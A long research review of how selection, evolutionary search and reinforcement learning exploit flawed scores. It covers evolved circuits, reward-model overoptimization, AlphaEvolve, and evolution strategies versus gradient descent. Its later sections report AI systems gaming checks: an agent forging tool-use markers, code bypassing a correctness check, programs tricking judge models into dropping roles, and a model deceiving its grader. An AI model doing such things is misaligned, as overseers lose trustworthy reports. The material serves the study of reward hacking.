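One false reading came from aliasing, in which an instrument samples too slowly and records a fast wave as a slow one. For example, an instrument that samples 1,000 times a second gives the same readings for a wave of 1,100 cycles per second as for one of 100. The circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) met their targets this way, by oscillating at a multiple of the desired frequency. Layzell avoided the problem with a device that converted frequency directly into voltage. The other false reading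 was the hum from mains electricity, which alternates 50 times a second in Britain, so his formula gave no credit for frequencies of 60 cycles per second or below.

Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also had to help evolution get started by rewarding any strong output signal, even noise. Half of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 per cent of the target frequency. But some other high-scoring circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory instead of oscillating steadily. The signals were stable enough during each two-millisecond measurement to score well.

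The guards against aliasing and mains hum didn't prevent this exploit, and the reward for any strong signal encouraged it. A change that makes a task easier to learn can therefore create a new way to score without doing the task.

Even the working oscillators sometimes depended on their surroundings. Some stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In Layzell's earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope he used to observe them was connected, because it gave them an electrical path to ground.

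### Selecting under several conditions at once

In later work, Thompson deliberately varied the conditions. He took the final population from the tone experiment and continued selection on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate, including temperature, power supply and differences in manufacture. Gordon and Bentley report in *On Evolvable Hardware* that some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

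Thompson and Layzell (2000) applied the method to the same tone problem in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*. They tested each candidate on four chips simultaneously and scored it by its lowest result, according to a presentation on the experiment by Silva and Floriano (2009). The final circuit worked almost perfectly and tolerated changes in temperature.

Scoring circuits by their lowest result instead of their average can change which one wins. Suppose one circuit scores 100 on three chips and 20 on the fourth, while another scores 75 on all four. The first has the higher average, 80 compared with 75, but the second wins if only the lowest result counts.

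However, variation may not fully explain the result. The cells in this experiment could use a clock, whereas the original circuit had to rely on components whose behaviour changed with temperature for its timing. To separate the two effects, researchers could give the circuits a clock but select them on a single chip, then test the winners on other chips.

In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi, a researcher at the University of Sussex, evolved robot controllers in simulation. A simulator usually models some features of the world well and others only crudely, so Jakobi randomly varied the crudely modelled features from one trial to the next. A controller that depended on them would then perform inconsistently. In 1995, Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey also found that evolved controllers behaved most similarly in simulation and on a real robot when the simulated noise was about as large as the real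 noise.

Gordon and Bentley report that John Koza's group evolved many circuits in simulation that it could not build, partly because the simulator allowed extremely high currents. Adrian Stoica's group found that circuits evolved on real hardware sometimes failed in simulation, so it tested some candidates in each generation on hardware and others in simulation. A circuit that relied on a peculiarity of either one risked a low score when tested in the other.

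### How variation makes a dependence costly

Suppose a circuit relies on a particular condition, such as the laboratory's usual temperature. This adds *b* points to its score when the condition holds and costs it *L* points when it doesn't. If the condition holds in a share *p* of the tests, the circuit's average advantage over one without this dependence is

*pb* − (1 − *p*)*L*

In a laboratory where the condition always holds, *p* is 1 and the dependence gives an advantage of *b*. If *b* is 10 and *L* is 40, the advantage disappears when the condition fails in one test out of five, and selection opposes the dependence when the condition fails more often than that. Some dependences bring no benefit and arise only because the score doesn't penalize them. For these, *b* is zero, so even occasional failures make the dependence a disadvantage.

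The designer would always have considered the dependence a flaw, but under constant conditions it had no effect on the score or even raised it. When conditions vary, greater dependence tends to go with a lower score. Selection can then remove the dependence, as the removal view predicts, if a suitable alternative appears.

### What variation can't reach

Varying the test conditions doesn't stop an exploit that works under all of them. Krcah's towers would be tall at any temperature and on any surface, and GenProg's empty list has nothing out of order whatever numbers the tests use. In these cases the score doesn't fully measure what the researchers want, so they have to change the score.

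Researchers also have to vary the right conditions, which is difficult if they don't know what a candidate depends on. Few people would think to unplug a soldering iron while testing an oscillator. Testing candidates in several rooms or laboratories could change many such conditions at once, without anyone having to list them.

Tests can also miss rare failures. If a circuit fails under one set of conditions in 1,000 and each candidate gets ten random tests, 99 per cent of such circuits will pass them all. More tests would help but take longer. Thompson's experiment involved about 250,000 evaluations of five seconds each, roughly two weeks in total. Testing every candidate on ten chips one after another would have taken about five months, so he planned to test the chips in parallel.

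Finally, a general solution may be too hard for selection to find. Gordon and Bentley describe an attempt by Julian Miller and Peter Thomson to evolve a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers, a task with only 64 possible input combinations. When Miller and Thomson scored candidates on a fixed subset, the circuits failed on the other combinations. Drawing a new random subset every generation didn't produce a general solution either. Gordon and Bentley suggest that evolution had "little memory" in this task. A circuit that did well on one generation's cases could lose to a different circuit in the next, before selection had built on its abilities.

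### How to measure whether repairs hold

Researchers could estimate how often closing one loophole ends the exploits by evolving many populations on each of, say, 20 simulated tasks chosen in advance. When a population found an exploit, they would close the loophole according to written rules and run selection for a fixed number of further generations. They could do this with both the existing population and a new random one, to see whether candidates adapted to one exploit find the next one sooner than new candidates do.

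Researchers could compare types of repair by assigning them to populations at random. Some populations might get a penalty for the observed behaviour, others a score that better reflects the intended job, and others more varied conditions. Judges who didn't know which repair a population had received could then watch the winners and test them in a separate simulator, since a better-hidden exploit would otherwise look like a success.

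The researchers could also put known faults into the simulators before the experiment. Then they would know how many remained after each repair and could test whether a simulator with one fault left produces fewer exploits than one with ten.

The results would apply only to runs of a similar length. If 60 repaired populations evolved for 1,000 generations without a new exploit, the true rate over that period could still be as high as about 5 per cent, and exploits that take longer to evolve might appear in a longer run.

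## Does stronger selection reduce exploits or increase them?

Running evolution for longer or choosing the winner from more candidates strengthens selection, which tends to raise the winner's score. The score may rise because the winner does the job better or because it gains more from errors in the score. According to Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". How soon this happens depends largely on how big the errors can get.

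### Goodhart's law as arithmetic

Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an error. The two are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an engineer tests 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, its expected score is about 3.55. On average, half of that is true value and half is error, because the two vary equally. The score therefore overstates the winner's value, but the winner is still much better than an average candidate.

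If errors vary more than value, they make up more of the winning score. For a candidate with score *u*, the expected value is

*u* × Var(value)/(Var(value) + Var(error))

When errors are twice as spread out as value, only a fifth of the winner's score is value. But a higher score still means a higher expected value, so more selection helps.

This changes when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds *x* is 1/*x*², for any *x* above 1. Among 10,000 candidates, the largest error is typically about 120, while the highest true value is about 3.9. The winner is nearly always the candidate with the largest error, and its true value is close to average.

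An exploit might instead add a fixed amount to the score. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has an exploit that adds 10 points, and the score is otherwise exact. The table shows the winner's expected true value in all three cases.

| Candidates tested | Normal errors | Rare 10-point exploit | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.37 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.50 | 0.03 |

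With the rare exploit, testing 100 candidates gives a better result than testing 1,000, because the exploit is usually absent from a sample of 100 but present in a sample of 1,000. The result improves slightly at 10,000 because about ten candidates then have the exploit, and selection picks the best of them.

### Selection on a learned reward

Developers of language models often can't write down a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The reward model's scores, including the wrong ones, are used to train the language model.

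Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as selection on such a score becomes stronger. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true value. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels. Then they selected answers using a small model's score and checked those answers against the gold score.

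The study compared two methods. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* answers and the computer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model's behaviour, the study used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability. For best-of-*n* it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 for the best of 100.

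If *d* is the square root of this divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the reward model and the method. In both cases the gold score rises and then falls, with the first curve peaking at *d* = *α*/2*β* and the second at *d* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 1). If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, for example, best-of-*n* would peak at *d* = 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000.

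One test question was a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" According to a small reward model, the best of ten answers was a sponge, which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which the small model scored much higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions vary erratically, and the steady rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

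Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because value would keep rising if the errors were of that kind. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that strong selection picks answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the gold scores. Enlarging the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal selection in the two methods. At equal scores from the small reward model, the methods looked more alike, and the gold score peaked somewhat higher with reinforcement learning.

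The gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out any gap between its scores and their judgements. The experiment also used models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found over-optimisation in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted it well.

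### Heavy tails and limited data

Developers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep a model close to behaviour that the reward model can score reliably. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose some very rare answers mistakenly receive a reward of *t*. A model that gives such answers with probability *c*/*t* gains about *c* in average reward. As *t* grows, the model can get the same gain by giving them less often, and with heavy tails the divergence shrinks towards zero. The model can therefore get an enormous average reward and incur almost no penalty while being no more useful than before.

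A similar result has been proved for plain selection, which keeps every candidate above some threshold. If errors have sufficiently heavy tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the survivors' average value back to the average for unselected candidates. If errors are independent of value and have sufficiently light tails, and value has no upper limit, the survivors' average value rises without limit.

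Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two reward models gave to random text and to text from a language model to find out which case applies in practice. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. But light tails guarantee good results only if errors are independent of value, and the researchers think real errors probably aren't. This may be why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall without signs of enormous errors. Capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case, but smaller exploits can remain.

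More recent work asks how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a simplified model in which the true values of answers are normally distributed. They proved that the average gain in true value can't exceed

*σ*√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of true value, *K* is the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, and *p* is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a prompt. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further does not raise the limit, and selection may exploit the reward model's errors.

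Because of the logarithm, additional data provides surprisingly weak protection. Doubling the useful divergence requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from 10,000 to 100 million, and raises the maximum gain by only about 40 per cent. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that their law explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance. The law gives developers a reason to set the strength of selection according to how much preference data they have.

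### Language models that write the mutations

Random changes break most programs, which limits how quickly evolution can find either solutions or exploits. A language model can write changes that make sense, so more of the trials go to promising candidates. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, users supply the evaluator, a program that runs and scores each candidate.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution for 23 problems and matched it for 36. The mathematicians also saw frequent exploits.

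In *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao (2025) describes a problem in which AlphaEvolve was scored on how close a set of points came to forming a polygon with every corner equally far from four others. The evaluator accepted distances that matched to high precision. AlphaEvolve promptly put many points in almost the same place, so the evaluator counted the distances as equal. Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or calculations that track the largest possible error and give credit only for the worst case.

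Stricter scoring worked well on the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can turn a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. A program that checks the sofa's position only at separate moments might miss a collision that happens in between. Georgiev and colleagues therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. With this score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02 per cent of the best known sofa. In a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with estimates of 1.74 and 1.77 for two earlier designs.

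Repairs worked less well when other language models helped to produce the score. In a guessing game, evolved programs earned money for identifying a hidden mathematical function and could ask simple questions of a cheap language model that knew the function. The best programs phrased their questions so that the model revealed it. The researchers then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, but the model often answered wrongly, and the resulting programs were less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

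In a logic puzzle, cheap language models played three guards who lie or tell the truth according to set rules. Programs could ask two questions to find a prize of $110. Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should have won every time, but it averaged only $83 because the models playing the guards misunderstood the questions. Selection then favoured clearer wording, and eventually messages that tricked the models into dropping their roles, which earned the full $110. Selection replaced a correct strategy with an exploit because the models' errors had lowered the correct strategy's score. Georgiev and colleagues report no fix for this puzzle.

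### Faster code and self-modifying agents

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved programs for graphics processors. It scored candidates by speed if their output matched that of a reference program. The company claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code, but outside researchers couldn't confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's statement that the system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

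Faults in KernelBench, a widely used set of tasks, then inflated the results of a revised system. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, found that its programs averaged 3.13 times the speed of the standard code, but only 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. The remaining gain of about 50 per cent shows that selection had produced real improvements as well as exploits. Some exploits had made programs appear 50 to 120 times faster, for instance by relying on quirks of a particular test. To fix this, they built a new benchmark that varies the inputs and starting conditions and measures speed in several ways.

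The Darwin Gödel Machine evolves coding agents that rewrite their own software. In one experiment, researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, such as a program that runs tests. They inserted markers when an agent really used a tool, and counted a claim as false if the agent wrote the markers itself. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that one agent scored highly without solving the problem, after changing the markers that the check relied on. The researchers had hidden the checking code while the agents modified themselves, and exploits were more frequent when they didn't hide it.

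Two projects from 2026 handled exploits differently. In the experiment on a language model's working memory described earlier, the researchers discarded the later program that had changed forbidden code and instead reported a result from almost 200 rounds earlier. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* notes that the default instructions for writing changes didn't specify which code was off limits. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, uses a second AI agent to inspect each program that passes evaluation. Programs that the agent flags as exploits can't become parents, which keeps known exploits from spreading. But programs are now also selected for passing this inspection, so selection will favour any exploit the agent misses.

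None of these projects shows that evolution finds more exploits than simpler methods do with the same language model. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling, in which a model writes many separate solutions, often does as well as evolutionary search while generating far less text. Researchers could measure the effect of selection by holding the model, the tasks and the amount of generated text constant while varying how strongly the score determines which programs become parents.

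### Searches that went further

A scoring rule may seem sound only because no search has been strong enough to find its flaw. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the dungeon game NetHack, where researchers rewarded agents for standing next to a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Earlier methods often failed, but an agent with an added reward for what a language model regarded as progress succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts. It stayed on the first level and ate a monster that caused hallucinations, which made other monsters look like the Oracle. This worked because the scoring code checked only appearances. Earlier algorithms had never found this exploit, and the researchers suggested that the added reward helped the agent explore rarer parts of the game.

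Better search can also lead agents away from an exploit. In an experiment with the game Minecraft, a fault in the scoring code rewarded agents for making an item when they had only made it appear in their inventory. The item was unusable, so agents that relied on this trick couldn't make the tools that earned larger rewards later. Agents trained first on a broad collection of human play relied on the trick. Those with additional training on the opening minutes of human games learned to make real tools instead. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that often reaches the later rewards will abandon the trick because using it lowers the total score.

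The removal view applies here because the exploit kept the agent from earning a higher score, and because training had made the better route easy enough to find. In NetHack, by contrast, the agent earned the same reward from the hallucinated Oracle as from the real one, with much less effort.

### Weakening the pressure with novelty search

If strong selection on an imperfect score causes trouble, researchers could select for something else. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search in 2008. It ignores the objective and favours candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. A candidate's novelty is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours seen so far:

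*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, *μᵢ*)

where *μ*₁ to *μₖ* are those behaviours. For a robot in a maze, the behaviour might be the place where it ends up.

Lehman and Stanley compared two kinds of selection in a maze where heading straight for the goal leads into a dead end. Selecting robots for getting closer to the goal solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search, which selects robots for reaching new places, solved it in 39. The first method gave robots better scores the closer they got to the wall in front of the goal, although the real route first led away from the goal. Novelty search stopped rewarding robots for entering the dead end once others had been there.

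Novelty search doesn't spread an exploit just because it scores well, but it doesn't remove exploits either. If researchers make their final choice by picking whichever of 10,000 novel candidates scores highest on the original objective, they bring back the selection they had avoided, and a candidate can still win because of a large error in its score. Novelty search also becomes less efficient when candidates can differ in many ways that are irrelevant to the task.

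Later methods combine novelty with quality. One, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates by type and keeps the best of each type, so a single high scorer can't take over the population. But the sorting can also be exploited. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, a system designed to fill an archive with programming puzzles covering every combination of ten skills. One language model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills they needed. In a trial that started from only three puzzles, the first model added comments saying that simple puzzles required advanced skills, and the second labelled them accordingly. The archive looked diverse but contained many mislabelled puzzles. To fix this, the researchers showed the labelling model only the code.

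Another project, Rainbow Teaming, used MAP-Elites to search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers. It scored each prompt by the probability, according to a reward model, that the answer was unsafe. The search filled the archive with prompts so unusual that the reward model misclassified safe answers as unsafe. Rainbow Teaming then switched to a judge that compares answers with one another, which was harder to exploit.

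### When more selection helps

When a score has no errors, stronger selection can only raise what the score measures. Some mathematical problems come close to this because a computer can check a proposed construction completely. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve on such problems and notes that once the checker is correct, researchers can let the search try anything. They still have to make sure the score reflects the mathematics they care about.

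Checking a few cases exactly isn't enough if researchers want a general solution. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a program that covers a square grid of any size with as few tiles as possible, leaving one gap in every row and column. They scored programs only on grids whose side was a perfect square, such as 4, 9 or 16. One resulting program was optimal for all of those grids but inconsistent for other sizes, which didn't affect its score.

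Learned judges can still be useful if their ratings don't decide the final result. Lange and colleagues used language models to predict which graphics programs would fail, with 73 to 82 per cent accuracy, then ran the most promising ones on real hardware. The hardware test could still reject a faulty program that a judge had wrongly approved. If the judge's rating had been the score, the same mistake would have helped the program spread.

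When developers have only a learned or partial score to select on, the amount of selection matters more. They can keep a better but more expensive measure, such as careful human judgement, out of the selection process and stop when results on it no longer improve. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, so developers who use one still need to know when to stop. Limiting how much a single result can add to the score also helps, because it prevents one huge error from outweighing every real improvement.

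Researchers can also use a strong search to find scoring faults before selection exploits them. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks for AI agents and found that leading models, given only the task description, could exploit the scoring of 323 of them, or 16 per cent. They then built a system that alternates between looking for exploits and repairing the scoring code. The system can repair only the exploits it finds, so a more capable model may still find others.

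## Does gradient-based training treat side effects differently from evolution?

Breeding, natural selection and most evolutionary algorithms choose among whole candidates, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single model. Gradient descent might therefore avoid side effects that spread because selection copies everything in a winner, but it may not avoid those caused by a flaw in the score.

### Whole candidates and single parameters

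Suppose a model has two parameters. Raising *a* by 1 raises the score by 2, while *b* has no effect. In an evolving population, candidates with a high *a* may also happen to have a high *b*, and selection then raises both. Gradient descent calculates a slope of 2 for *a* and 0 for *b*, so it raises *a* and does not change *b*.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes both processes with one formula. Leaving out momentum and noise, which he adds as separate terms, the change in the parameters is

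Δ*θ* = **M***f*

For a population, *θ* is the list of average parameters, *f* lists the slope of performance against each parameter, and **M** is a table of the parameters' variances and covariances. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.8, the population moves by 2 in *a* and by 1.6 in *b*. In plain gradient descent, **M** has the same number along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so *b* doesn't move.

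Frank derives the formula from the Price equation and shows that the slopes become gradients as a population varies less around its average. Like the Price equation, the formula can't be used to predict anything without further assumptions.

Gradient descent therefore prevents hitchhiking between unrelated parameters, but it doesn't prevent pleiotropy. If *T* measures the side effect and *S* the score, a small gradient step changes the side effect by about

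Δ*T* ≈ *α* ∇*T* · ∇*S*

where the dot means multiplying the two slopes for each parameter and adding up the results. Suppose the side effect equals *a* + *b*. A step with *α* = 0.1 raises it by 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 1 × 0) = 0.2, although *b* stays the same, because *a* affects both the score and the side effect. The sign of this product matters in the same way as the sign of the covariance in a population.

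Reinforcement learning that uses only a final reward brings back some hitchhiking. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard method for language models, the model writes several answers to a question, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that GRPO applies the same adjustment to every word of an answer. A useless phrase in a correct answer is therefore reinforced along with the reasoning, like the walking robot's twitch. Over many questions these adjustments tend to cancel out, unless the phrase is more common in correct answers than in wrong ones.

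### Evolution strategies as a noisy gradient

Evolution strategies (ES) lie between the two approaches. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to train all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion of them. In each round, the computer makes *N* copies of the model, adds different random noise *εₙ* to each copy's parameters and scores the copies. It then updates the original model:

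*θ* ← *θ* + *α* (1/*N*) Σ *Zₙεₙ*

*Zₙ* is how many standard deviations a copy's reward is above or below the average. The method moves towards the changes in high-scoring copies and away from those in low-scoring ones, rather than copying a winner.

A model with one parameter shows why this approximates a gradient. Suppose the score is 10 and the slope is 2. Raising the parameter by 0.1 gives a score of 10.2, and lowering it by 0.1 gives 9.8. Multiplying the first score by +1 and the second by −1, then averaging the results, gives 0.2. Dividing that by the size of the change, 0.1, gives the slope, 2. With billions of parameters, random changes to the other parameters disturb each estimate, but the disturbances cancel out on average.

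According to Ba and colleagues, if the rewards aren't standardised, the expected update in evolution strategies (ES) is exactly proportional to the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average score of randomly altered copies of the model. When the alterations are small, this is nearly the gradient of the model's own score.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proved a related result for training that randomly mutates a network's parameters and uses the effect on the error to decide which mutations to keep. When mutations are very small, this is equivalent to gradient descent with random noise, and the average over many independent runs follows gradient descent without the noise. Simulations showed the same correspondence for mutations of ordinary size.

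These results don't cover crossover, large mutations or a language model that rewrites a program. They also describe averages, whereas developers usually release a model from one run, including any changes caused by that run's noise.

### Parameters that don't affect the score

Gradients put no pressure on anything that never affects the score, such as a schemer's unused machinery. Evolution strategies can still make that machinery decay, because they keep changing irrelevant parameters at random.

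Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, worked out how far these random changes carry a model. If nearly all of its *d* parameters are irrelevant to the task, the squared distance from the starting point after *T* rounds is about

*α*²*Td*/*N*

The model trained with evolution strategies (ES) had about 4 billion parameters, and training used *α* = 0.00075 and 30 copies per round. The formula predicts that the model will move a distance of 87 after 100 rounds and 173 after 400, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO, a gradient-based method, moved the same model by only 1.0 and 1.8 over the corresponding stages of training, with broadly similar accuracy on the trained tasks. Almost all of the movement under ES was therefore random drift. *Hyper-ES* (2026) also proves that irrelevant changes accumulate, and describes direct ES as unstable for large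 language models.

This resembles the decay of unused abilities in bacteria. Researchers disagree about whether it damages language models. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Under ES, accuracy on the puzzle stopped improving after about 200 rounds, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, kept falling and ended about 10 per cent below its best level. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

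Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn. ES lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 78.3. On an instruction-following test, ES raised accuracy from 79.7 to 81.9 per cent and GRPO lowered it to 78.4. Tripling the number of ES rounds per task caused much more forgetting of the earlier tasks.

Ba and colleagues found that large drift doesn't always cause forgetting. They trained three models on school mathematics problems and tested them on five other tasks, counting a question as solved if any of 32 answers was right. Average performance on those tasks rose under ES and fell under GRPO for all three models. When they reset most of the changed parameters to their original values, keeping only the largest changes, accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' result to overfitting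 on a training set of only 200 examples.

The choice of measure partly explains the disagreement. GRPO tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, which improves the typical answer but makes it less likely that any of 32 attempts will solve a hard problem. In one of Ba and colleagues' models, GRPO raised average single-answer accuracy from 44.1 to 47.1 per cent but lowered the share of questions solved within 32 attempts from 78.6 to 77.0 per cent. ES raised both, to 45.9 and 80.4 per cent. Less varied answers are a side effect of GRPO, so neither method is free of side effects, and a developer's choice between them depends partly on which abilities the model needs to keep.

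### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

Many developers add weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step:

*θ* ← (1 − *λ*)*θ* + *α*∇*S*(*θ*)

If weight decay shrinks each parameter by a fraction *λ* of 0.0001 at every step, a parameter that doesn't affect the score loses half its value in about 6,900 steps. A useful parameter settles where the gradient updates balance the shrinkage, much as mutation and selection balance in Haldane's formula.

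Studies of delayed generalisation, or "grokking", show that weight decay can remove a side effect in practice. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, using 30 per cent of the possible sums. The network soon memorised all of these but failed on the rest. Thousands of training steps later, it began to get the rest right too.

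The network had been building a general method for some time before the seemingly sudden improvement, but it still relied heavily on memorised answers. In the last phase, called "cleanup", weight decay removed those answers, and accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

This case met the conditions of the removal view because memorisation needed large parameters, which weight decay penalised, and the network had a general method to replace it. Both methods answered the training examples correctly, so the pressure to switch came mainly from weight decay, which the researchers had added.

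Weight decay shrinks parameters based only on their size, whether they produce a harmful behaviour or a useful ability that training doesn't exercise. It also can't remove a side effect that depends on parameters the model needs for its task, because the gradient restores them.

### The advantage of flat regions

Random changes can favour solutions that still work when altered slightly. If the score is the height of a landscape, these solutions lie on broad hills and fragile ones lie on narrow peaks.

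In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001), Claus Wilke and colleagues evolved 40 pairs of populations of self-copying programs in Avida. One population in each pair mutated four times as often as the other. In 12 pairs, the main program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the main program from the high-mutation population. When the two competed, the faster program won at low mutation rates, but the slower one won once the rate was high enough. For example, if 40 per cent of the faster program's offspring work and 70 per cent of the slower one's do, a program that copies itself 1.5 times as fast still loses, because 1.5 × 0.4 is less than 0.7.

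ES has a similar preference, because it improves the average score of altered copies. Near the top of a smooth peak, this average is about

*S* − *σ*²*C*/2

where *σ* is the size of the random changes and *C* measures how sharply the peak curves. Take a sharp peak with a score of 10 and a curvature of 8, and a flatter one with a score of 9 and a curvature of 1. If *σ* is 1, the averages are 6 and 8.5, so the flatter peak is better. If *σ* is 0.1, they are 9.96 and about 9.0, and the sharp peak is better.

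This would reduce exploits if exploits tended to be fragile. Feldt's braking software had to produce numbers large enough to roll over to zero, so a small change might have ruined its score. But GenProg's program that always returned an empty list would probably survive many changes, because it had little code that a change could break.

Gradient-based training can favour flat regions too. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty from the reward when the gradient is steep. They tested this on school mathematics problems, judged by a second language model. Without a penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to deceive the judge, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. Accuracy was 55.5 per cent with the usual KL penalty and 67.8 per cent with the new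 one. In a smaller model that also learned to deceive the judge, they saw excessive brackets and invented formatting tags.

So a preference for flat regions can help a great deal, even without evolution. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could also favour a flat but wrong solution, although they didn't observe this.

### A test with short answers

Qiu and colleagues compared GRPO and ES on a score that was easy to exploit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer briefly and scored each answer only on how close its length was to that of the shortest correct answer. They used two training questions, eight test questions and four runs per setting. Both methods generated 30 answers per question in each round.

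| Method | Penalty for leaving the original model | Average score | KL divergence from the original | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 0.867 | 0.86 | sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.35 | sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 | 1.59 | not observed |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 | 1.38 | not observed |
| ES, smaller changes | none | 0.889 | 0.27 | not observed |
| ES, larger changes | none | 0.919 | 0.81 | not observed |

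With little or no penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. ES used no penalty, scored at least as well, and did not produce such strings.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES improves a whole neighbourhood of models, and that a model that exploits the score usually has worse neighbours. They add that GRPO chooses each word at random during training, so it has many chances to find a symbol that exploits the score. In their version of ES, each altered copy of the model always chose its most likely next word. They describe the broader explanation, that ES smooths out a jagged score, as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

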